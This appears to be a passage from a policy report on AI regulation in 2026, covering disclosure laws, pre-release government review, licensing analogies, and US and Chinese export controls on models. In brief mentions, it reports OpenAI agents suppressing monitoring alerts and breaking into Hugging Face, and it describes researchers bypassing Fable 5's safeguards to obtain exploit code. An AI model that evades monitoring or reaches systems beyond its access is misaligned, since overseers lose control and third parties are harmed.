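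The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would bar new state obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California and New York laws. On 19 November Trahan, a Democrat, proposed letting more protective state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte, a Republican, has not agreed to the changes and that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Supporters of a single federal rule want to spare companies conflicting requirements. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, objects to even a three-year freeze on state laws, saying at a debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

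### How much access these rules cost

The American rules should delay a release very little. The company can publish its report on launch day, no step makes customers wait for an official, and the leading developers already published similar documents before SB 53. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with the law in force, but this is weak evidence because nobody knows when it would have released the model without the law. At the December debate, Matt Schruers of the technology trade group CCIA warned that conflicting state rules could lead some services to leave a state. His example was age verification, a different kind of duty from publishing a safety framework.

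The European rules could plausibly cost more, because outside evaluation takes time and the fines are larger. Companies have certainly launched AI products later in the EU than elsewhere, but the best-known delays had other causes:

| Product | First launch elsewhere | Arrival in the EU | Law behind the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Privacy |
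| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Unclear |

Ireland's privacy regulator raised concerns about Bard and later asked Meta to postpone training its models on Europeans' posts. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, for its delay. ChatGPT was already in use in Italy when an order from the country's privacy regulator led to it being unavailable there for about four weeks in 2023. In September 2024, Meta withheld the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 model from companies and individuals based in the EU. It complained of unpredictable regulation, and its main dispute was over using Europeans' data for training.

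These cases all predate August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models first applied. Some companies may have held back in anticipation of the Act, and a company that skips Europe without announcing it leaves little evidence, so the effect on access could be larger than these cases suggest. But the delay to Bard came from a privacy rule rather than a safety rule, and repealing the AI Act would not have brought it to Europe any sooner. AFP reports that in 2026 US export control orders made EU regulators wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos.

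### Whether disclosure is enough

Critics object that disclosure laws can alert a state to a danger it has no power to stop. If a company publishes a model's weights on the same morning as its risk report, officials will read the warning too late to act on it. The fines are also small. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue, compared with €15 million in the EU. Legislators in California and New York considered stronger rules. New York's original bill prohibited releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the governor negotiated the clause's removal. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the federal government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

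The usual objection to giving governments power over AI releases is that they do not yet know enough to use it well. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have barred the use of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a state board to oversee developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The California State Assembly analysis quotes him as agreeing that the state could not wait for a disaster, but insisting that rules rest on evidence about what AI systems can do. Frameworks and incident reports should supply some of that evidence. For example, they could show which tests predict real failures, which a regulator would need to know if it later had to decide on releases.

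Disclosure has already helped one regulator build a case. In his complaint, Bonta cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts, and argues that the company's public safety promises were deceptive. Regulators would find it harder to show that a company had contradicted itself if it published nothing.

The reply is weaker where a law excludes the most useful evidence. Regulators learn the most from near misses, with the least harm, but SB 53 leaves many of them out. Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Those changes would improve the evidence without delaying any release, so they seem worth making whether or not Congress later gives officials the power to stop releases.

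## Government review before release

Under a licensing system, a developer may release a model only after officials have examined and approved it. China requires this for chatbots and similar services offered to the public. Neither US nor EU law requires it for general-purpose AI models. Since June 2026, the US government has reviewed the strongest American models before release. It describes the review as voluntary, though some critics call it licensing.

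### The parts of a licensing system

A legislature that wants to license AI models must first decide what developers have to submit. Documents are easy to provide, but officials can verify little from them. API access lets officials test the finished product and its safeguards. A version without safeguards, like those AISI used for Zero Energy, lets them see what a thief or a skilled attacker could get out of the model. Access to the weights would allow the deepest testing, but spies could steal the extra copy.

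The main civilian tester of AI models in the US is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) reports that the three companies agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI test their unreleased models. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, but Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gold that it has fewer staff and less computing power than the companies. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, from Tom's Hardware, adds that CAISI has no permanent legal standing. One director lost the job after four days, reportedly because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic. An office in that position would find it hard to keep the president's opinion of a company from affecting its licensing decisions.

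The standard of proof is probably the hardest part of a review rule to write. No developer could prove that a general-purpose model is safe, because testers find only the dangers they look for. But if officials had to prove that a model was dangerous, it would pass whenever they ran out of time. A workable rule might require the developer to show that the model lacks the abilities on a set list, or that its safeguards withstand a set amount of expert attack.

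The law also needs a deadline and a rule for what happens when officials miss it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a company begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying unless the agency objects, but the company can't sell the drug until the agency approves it, however long that takes.

Officials might approve a model, refuse it or attach conditions, such as turning off some cybersecurity functions. Since providers change hosted models often, the law must also define which changes need a new application. For medical devices that use AI, the FDA can approve a plan of future changes in advance, so the maker doesn't have to reapply for each one. Developers also need a quick way to appeal, since winning in court after a year does little good if rivals overtook the model after six months.

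### Medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants

Supporters of licensing often point to industries where Americans already accept it.

| | New medicine | New aircraft design | Nuclear plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the applicant submits | Trial results, manufacturing details, proposed label | Design data, ground and flight tests | Safety analysis of the design and site |
| Who tests | The company runs trials and the FDA reviews the data | The manufacturer, partly through staff who act for the regulator | The applicant, with checks by the regulator |
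| Standard of proof | Substantial evidence that it works, with benefits that outweigh the risks | Compliance with detailed safety rules | Reasonable assurance of adequate protection for the public |
| Typical time | 6 to 12 months | 5 to 9 years | Several years, though a 2025 order aims for 18 months |
| Appeal | Within the agency, then the courts | Within the agency, then the courts | Agency hearings, then the courts |

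Drug trials are a useful example of how to widen access gradually, because they begin with a few dozen volunteers and expand as evidence of safety accumulates. But the FDA approves a fixed substance for stated uses, and a trial with a few thousand patients can predict the effect on millions because human bodies respond in broadly similar ways. A general-purpose AI model has no fixed list of uses, and the people most likely to cause a disaster with it will be looking for something the testers missed.

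Aircraft regulators rely on rules that grew out of decades of crash investigations. AI has no comparable record yet, and incident reporting could help build one. Aviation also shows how a regulator can come to depend on the companies it regulates. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congressional investigators found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the US regulator about new flight-control software. AI testers have a similar problem, because the developer usually understands the model far better than they do.

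Nuclear power is the closest match for the type of harm, since an accident can hurt people who never chose to use the product, but AI develops much faster. The American company NuScale applied for approval of a small reactor design at the end of 2016 and received final certification in early 2023, by which time an AI model would be several generations out of date. Refusing to approve a reactor also protects the people who would have lived near it, whereas refusing an AI model protects nobody if people can download an equally capable one from another country.

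### The proposals of 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, brought the idea to a wide audience in May 2023. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee, he proposed an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. He also called for independent audits and for tests of whether a model had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself to other machines. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside him, asked for a safety review like the FDA's. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

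Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) set out a fuller design in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting to inform regulators, and powers to enforce compliance. The standards would include risk assessments before release, outside scrutiny and continued monitoring. Requiring a licence to develop or release a model was the strongest enforcement measure they considered, and they reserved it for the riskiest activities, where weaker rules seemed inadequate. They also warned that regulation could slow innovation and that companies might capture the regulator.

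Congress adopted none of this, and Altman changed his position. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. By 2026 his company, OpenAI, was again asking for legislation. It wants mandatory national rules based on capability, with common testing and independent assessment, and has proposed that the federal government lead the testing through a stronger CAISI. This may be less than Altman asked for in 2023, because the government could require testing without having the power to block a release.

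### China's approval system

China has run an approval system since August 2023. Any company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The company can't lawfully launch the service until officials accept the filing. The rule exempts research and models not offered to the public in mainland China.

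A technical standard from 2024 sets out what the company must show. It lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". The company prepares a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of sampled questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer, so a company can't pass by making the model refuse everything. The company sends its results to the provincial office of the CAC, and the national office makes the final decision.

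The CAC counted 302 approved services at the end of 2024 and more than 700 at the end of 2025. Companies that build an app on an approved model can use a simpler local registration. China has therefore shown that a state can license AI services in large numbers. The system delayed early access. Baidu introduced its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, when the first approvals arrived. The system has not kept Chinese developers far behind the frontier. In July 2026 the start-up Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which largely matched the best American models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story.

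China's system is weaker evidence for licensing meant to prevent catastrophe. A regulator can write questions in advance and quickly check a sample of answers for forbidden content, but AISI needed months of preparation to find out whether a model could break into a hardened network. China's system also shows how easily officials can use a safety review to control political speech.

### Executive Order 14409

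President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials with its hacking ability. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a review with these steps:

1. Officials build a classified benchmark that measures a model's cyber abilities, and they set the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
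2. A developer can ask whether a model it is developing qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The terms must protect confidentiality and intellectual property and guard against insiders.
4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners that receive the model early.

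The 30 days come before release to trusted partners, which precedes public release. The order doesn't limit how long the trusted-partner stage may last, so the public could wait much longer than a month. It also doesn't specify what a developer must show to move on to public release.

Another clause provides that nothing in this section of the order authorises a mandatory licence, "preclearance" or permit for new AI models. It does not affect officials' powers under other laws, including export controls. The order also gives companies no new rights enforceable in court, so a developer can't use the order itself to challenge a designation.

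The review covers only cyber ability. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify, although CAISI tests for biological and chemical dangers under its separate agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a major developer could decline to take part and that 30 days could be too short to find a model's dangers. It also warns that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems would create a target for attackers.

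### The release of GPT-5.6

Before the new process was ready, OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to government officials for about a month and was planning an ordinary public launch. On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, which led Anthropic to withdraw them. Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its launch to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that officials made the request because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

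Altman told his staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which cites The Information. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also called Altman to warn him not to go ahead unless more agencies agreed.

On 26 June, about 20 companies received the model. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each one and that OpenAI had not expected such tight limits. OpenAI put it more softly in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, writing that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. But it objected that such a process keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders, and said it should not become the long-term default.

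The limits applied to all three versions of the model. In tests, Sol, the strongest, found flaws in the code of Chrome and Firefox but did not build a complete working attack on its own. Terra cost half as much as GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, and performed about as well. OpenAI found that all three versions improved at cyber tasks when they had more time to reason. Even so, withholding Terra probably prevented little harm beyond what GPT-5.5 could already cause, and it kept a cheaper model from nearly everyone.

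CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). So outsiders can't judge whether the delay made the model safer.

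### The unpublished August framework

Officials finished the framework for later releases by their deadline at the start of August but decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. At a meeting on 4 August, officials showed the final text to invited companies but did not let them scan or photograph it. Some companies following the framework have had to rely on their memory of the text, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

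Most public information about the Trump administration's AI framework comes from unnamed people who attended meetings about it. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk". During the 30-day review, which involves several agencies, the framework limits which employees can use the model and requires a high-security environment and detailed logs of access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes the tests more relevant but leaves less time to fix any problems.

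The framework excludes open models, which nobody can recall after release, so the government reviews only models that a provider can still correct or switch off. Officials may have wanted to avoid burdening American open-weight developers, who compete with Chinese ones. But the exclusion gives a company that wants to avoid review a reason to publish its weights.

Companies outside the meetings have the least information. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know the thresholds or who the trusted partners were. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right has called for the framework to be published. According to one of Axios's sources, the government's definition amounts to telling companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model. That may work for three laboratories in regular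 contact with the White House, but a start-up about to train its first large model would have to guess whether the definition covers it.

OpenAI's Astra is the clearest known use of the framework. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman confirmed that officials had reviewed the model and said the process was voluntary, "But we of course did it." OpenAI released Astra in early September. No public account gives the length of the review or its results. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI described delaying parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen safeguards, but did not mention the government's review. Some or all of the review may have taken place during that delay, and any part that did would not have held up public access further.

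### Voluntary review or licensing

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case that the review is voluntary in name only. The think tank, which is close to the Democratic Party, argues that the president in effect decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government had forced a rival's models off the market, so it had good reason to think that refusing would harm it. The think tank also warns that a president could abuse this power by secretly giving one political party early access to a new model before an election, or by holding back a company's model while a competitor in which his family had invested released its own. It accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants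 disclosure and court review.

After reports in July that the White House had given GPT-5.6 a "green light", a White House official replied that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) notes that the official cited the order's clause against licensing. A week later, CNBC's sources said the government planned to use Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws, to decide which companies could have new models early. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen who joined their early-access programmes. The White House again called any cooperation voluntary.

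The official is right that no statute makes it illegal to release a new model without this review. But the denial is hard to accept as a description of what happened in June. OpenAI had planned an open launch, publicly called the delay bad news, and went ahead with the full release only after officials had finished their tests. For the few companies at the frontier, that is close to licensing in practice. It also lacks much of what makes licensing tolerable elsewhere, such as the FDA's readable standards, reasons for refusal and right of appeal. There is less evidence about the period after August, and companies may now find the review easy to work with.

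### When a delay is worth its cost

Whatever its legal form, a review that delays a release takes something from the public in exchange for a chance of preventing harm. A simple inequality gives the condition for the delay to pay:

p × L × r > B × t

Here p is the chance that, without the delay, someone would seriously misuse the model during that time. L is the loss from that misuse, and r is the share of the loss that the delay prevents. B is the daily benefit the public would get from the model beyond what existing models provide, and t is the length of the delay in days.

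The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose a model would bring $50 million of extra benefit a day, so a 30-day government delay would cost $1.5 billion. Suppose also that serious misuse has probability p and would cause $100 billion in losses, and that the delay would prevent half of them. The expected saving is p × $50 billion, which exceeds the cost if p is above 3%. With the same figures, the 13 days between GPT-5.6's limited and general release would cost $650 million, and the expected saving would exceed that if p were above 1.3%.

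Both results amount to the same risk of 0.1% per day. A longer delay does more harm but also covers more days on which an attack could happen, so its length cancels out if the daily risk and the other quantities stay constant. Only a change in one of these quantities should end a delay, and r can change very quickly.

| Share of the loss prevented (r) | Chance of misuse needed over 30 days (p) | Average per day |
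|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 15% | 0.5% |
| 0.05 | 30% | 1% |
| 0.015 | 100% | 3.3% |

If the share is below 0.015, no probability is high enough to justify the delay. The share falls towards zero when attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere. Kimi K3 appeared three weeks after GPT-5.6's limited launch, so if officials had held GPT-5.6 back for 30 days, the last nine might have prevented very little. That depends on whether K3 was as good at hacking as it was on general tests, which the CNBC story does not establish. A company can also weaken its own restriction by releasing a similar model to the public. OpenAI put GPT-6.2 on general sale two weeks after limiting a model with comparable cyber capabilities to vetted security teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs*. The public version has stricter safeguards, so the earlier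 restriction may still have prevented some misuse.

Even without a rival model, r, the share of the expected loss that a delay prevents, can be low, because the delay may only postpone an attack. A delay prevents loss only if defenders repair software or the developer strengthens its safeguards in the meantime. If 80% of likely attackers have no equally capable model and the repairs would prevent 60% of the damage they could do, r is 0.48. If a rival's release cuts that 80% to 10%, r falls to 0.06, and the chance of misuse needed to justify the delay rises from about 3% to 25%.

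The largest uncertainty is L, the cost of a successful attack. If that cost is $1 trillion, the delay in the first example is worthwhile at a probability of 0.3%, but if it is $10 billion, the probability must be 30%. Experts could easily disagree about L by that much. The formula also gives equal weight to a small chance of an enormous disaster and a moderate chance of a smaller one when their expected costs are the same, though many people would reasonably pay more to avoid the enormous one.

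When government review limits a new model to a preview group, the companies in that group benefit while their competitors wait. Defenders outside the group may be more exposed to attackers who already have other tools. Each new model brings another delay. In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects the first few weeks of delay to do little harm, since developers need some of that time anyway, but he considers delays of months dangerous to America's lead.

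Mowshowitz also points out that the review slows releases but not companies' internal development of models. The calculation covers only misuse by outsiders, and delaying a release does not reduce the risk from a model that its developer is already running, such as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

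## Export controls and orders to withdraw a model

Three days after Anthropic released the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export law to bar foreigners from using them, and Anthropic shut both down worldwide. The order was binding, unlike the voluntary review the White House had announced ten days earlier, and it took effect the same evening. In October China proposed export controls on its own models, but foreigners would still be able to use those models online.

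### How export law reaches a model

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover goods such as chips, as well as software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A company may need a licence to export any of these, depending on the item, the destination and the buyer.

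Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, a laboratory in California that gives controlled source code to a Brazilian engineer on a work visa has exported the code to Brazil. Permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

New export rules can take months to pass through public comment. BIS can avoid the wait by sending a company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a particular transaction now needs a licence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Customers keep the chips they have when a letter stops future shipments, but a letter about a hosted model can take away a product that people are already using.

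### Weights, outputs and remote use

How well export law supports a control on AI depends on what the government is trying to control.

| Target of the control | Whom it mainly affects | Support in export law |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Foreign staff who handle them, and anyone abroad who receives a copy | Strongest |
| Dangerous outputs, such as attack code | Foreign users who ask for them | Arguable |
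| Any remote use | Every foreign user | Weakest |

Export control law fits model weights best because a company can transfer them as it would a blueprint. The Biden administration put some model weights on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped that rule within months. Ordinary users of a hosted model never receive its weights, so a control on weights would not affect them. The developer's foreign employees would be affected, however, and Rozenshtein warns that they could include the researchers needed to fix the problem that worries the government.

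An output could count as "technology" if it gave someone the information needed to build or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. Controlling only those outputs could leave most uses unrestricted, provided officials trusted the developer's filters. Commerce did not do this in June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter to Anthropic named two whole models and no particular outputs.

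Remote use is the hardest to fit into export law. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that those opinions were still on the bureau's website when Commerce wrote to Anthropic. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power.

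Commerce's best reply is probably that selling access to a model gives away some of the technology if a foreign laboratory can copy part of the model's ability by collecting its answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this with ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes recover source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs. If that risk doesn't make a program controlled technology, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should make a chatbot's answers controlled technology.

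Commerce cited two legal grounds in its letter. The first is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets BIS require a licence where an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gives the second ground some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using it against every foreigner.

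Anthropic might also have relied on an exemption for software already in wide circulation, but that defence is hard to reconcile with the argument about remote use. If answering prompts does not hand over the model, it does not put the model into circulation either, even when there are millions of prompts.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released the two models, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with strict safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went only to a few trusted security partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of their report within three days of the launch.

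Commerce's letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. The letter required Anthropic to have a licence before any foreign person could use either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its older models running.

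On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic restored that model to a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

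Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Subscribers could use the model within their plans until 7 July, after which they had to spend usage credits. Anthropic did not link the change in price to the order.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable future models, along with staff and computing power to help test them. The order therefore probably strengthened the voluntary review as well.

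### Whether the danger justified the order

David Sacks, the former White House adviser, gave the fullest account of the government's reasons. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, that the company refused, and that the government turned to export controls reluctantly, as a last resort. Sacks said the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon".

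Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night, said that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. According to Anthropic, the technique was narrow and had revealed a few simple flaws that were already known. Neither this statement nor the company's statement of 30 June responded to the claim that it had refused to act.

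Later tests supported Anthropic on the main technical point. Anthropic reports that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If these results are right, the marginal risk was close to zero, because an attacker could have got the same help from models that stayed on sale. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but other laboratories could easily check it. Anthropic also says that testers at CAISI, which belongs to the department that issued the order, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong.

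The order is easier to defend if judged by what officials knew on 12 June. A bypass found within three days of launch could have been the first of many, and nobody had yet compared Fable 5's output with that of other models. Anthropic could switch a hosted model back on, so a mistaken shutdown would do limited damage. These seem fair reasons for a pause of a few days to run the comparison. They are weaker reasons for a pause of 19 days, and they don't explain why the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. Some observers suspected that officials were punishing Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court.

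The government also had no published standard for how serious a bypass must be before it orders a withdrawal. Anthropic thinks perfect resistance to bypasses is currently impossible for any developer, so a rule that any bypass justifies a recall would stop nearly all new releases. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale that scores a bypass on four things:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker models
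- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

On Anthropic's evidence, the June bypass would score very low on the first. A scale like this would be more useful if officials could repeat the scoring themselves, since otherwise a company would be grading faults in its own product. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS instead identify the technical features that concern it and publish them as an entry on the control list. Developers would then know before a launch whether they needed a licence.

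### Customers, foreign staff and allies

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Most of them could switch to Anthropic's older models or a competitor's, but businesses that had built products on Fable 5 had less time to adapt. One of these, Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026). Legion said it had a contractual right to use the model, which was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It asked the judge to cancel the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

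No court ruled on the order, because Legion dropped its case once access returned and Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Legion's lawyer Diana Shutzer, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, said every company building on American AI still faces "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". Commerce could send a similar letter and again lift the order before a judge had time to rule.

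Because of the order, Anthropic's foreign employees could not use the company's best models for two weeks, while the company needed to repair the safeguards on one of them. Their American colleagues also lost ordinary use of Fable 5, but the legal bar applied only to the foreign employees.

The government made no exception for allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, yet the order treated British officials like any other foreign persons. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government over access to Mythos 5 for its international security partners.

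A future order might affect only foreigners. HSF Kramer notes that during the shutdown Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality. If it can use that information to identify foreign users next time, Americans would keep their access. That would reduce the total harm, but American customers, who had the most reason to complain and the best chance of being heard in Washington, would have less reason to object. Users everywhere would also have to give up some privacy to prove that they qualify.

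### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out the terms. Developers would need a licence to export the weights, source code or other core technology of a model that meets any one of three tests:

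- training computation of at least 10²⁶ FLOP
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the world's top ten for certain capabilities

The parameter test would have the most effect at first. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ FLOP by 20 October, and that the largest training runs were around 2 × 10²⁵. Four models had more than 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. Chinese laboratories are short of computing power and often build large sparse models, which a compute threshold alone would miss. A laboratory could stay just under 2 trillion parameters, but that may become a disadvantage. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

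The top-ten test is much vaguer. ChinaTalk notes that the ministries did not name a body to do the ranking, and that the criteria include safety, training efficiency and how often people use the model. A popular, efficiently trained model could qualify without being especially capable.

What a foreign user would notice depends on how the model reaches them:

| Route to the foreign user | Treatment under the draft |
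|---|---|
| App, website or API | No export licence |
| Small version running on the user's device | No export licence |
| Weights that are already public | No export licence |
| New public release of weights above a threshold | Licence, with automatic approval available |
| Chinese company's own servers abroad | Licence, with automatic approval available |
| Another company's servers abroad | Licence, case by case |

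This is nearly the reverse of the American order, in which Commerce restricted remote use of models whose weights never left Anthropic. China would control the transfer of weights and leave remote use alone. Foreigners could still use Chinese chatbots, but whether they could run a model on their own machines would depend on the licences.

*China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a state-media report in Global Times, says the ministry has promised that open releases could go ahead as soon as the developer files an application. If officials keep this promise, the draft may change little for people who download models. But developers would still have to apply, and a later government could stop approving applications automatically. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, cites the analyst Alex Colville, who finds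 it unclear how the promise would work in practice and expects the rules to delay or prevent some partnerships with foreign cloud companies.

The draft also covers some models because of their training data. A developer could not export a model trained on what China classes as "core data", and would need a licence to export one trained on "important data", even if the data stayed in China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) describes an exemption for models whose training data is no more than 0.1% important data, if the developer meets several other conditions. Another item would ban the export of certain AI tools for writing malicious code to attack critical systems, which is closer to a control on dangerous abilities than anything in the American letter.

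Public consultation closed on 15 November. The controls were still a proposal on 3 December, according to HSF Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). One part has been in force since 16 October and requires companies to register with the commerce ministry before they transfer or license any of the listed technologies abroad. DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to a state-linked account quoted in *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026).

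Chinese developers have become more cautious since the announcement. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models and that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. The draft may have contributed, but its effect is hard to separate from other causes. Beijing had sent several other signals about AI risk, and a company can earn more from a model that customers can't download.

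American export rules may delay Chinese models too. Since 19 November, BIS has required certain overseas data centres to get permission before renting large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations as saying that the gap between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all such access. Users in every country would then wait longer for models like Kimi K3. Some data centres already providing the service have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, whereas Anthropic had 90 minutes to adjust.

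### What people lost when a model disappeared
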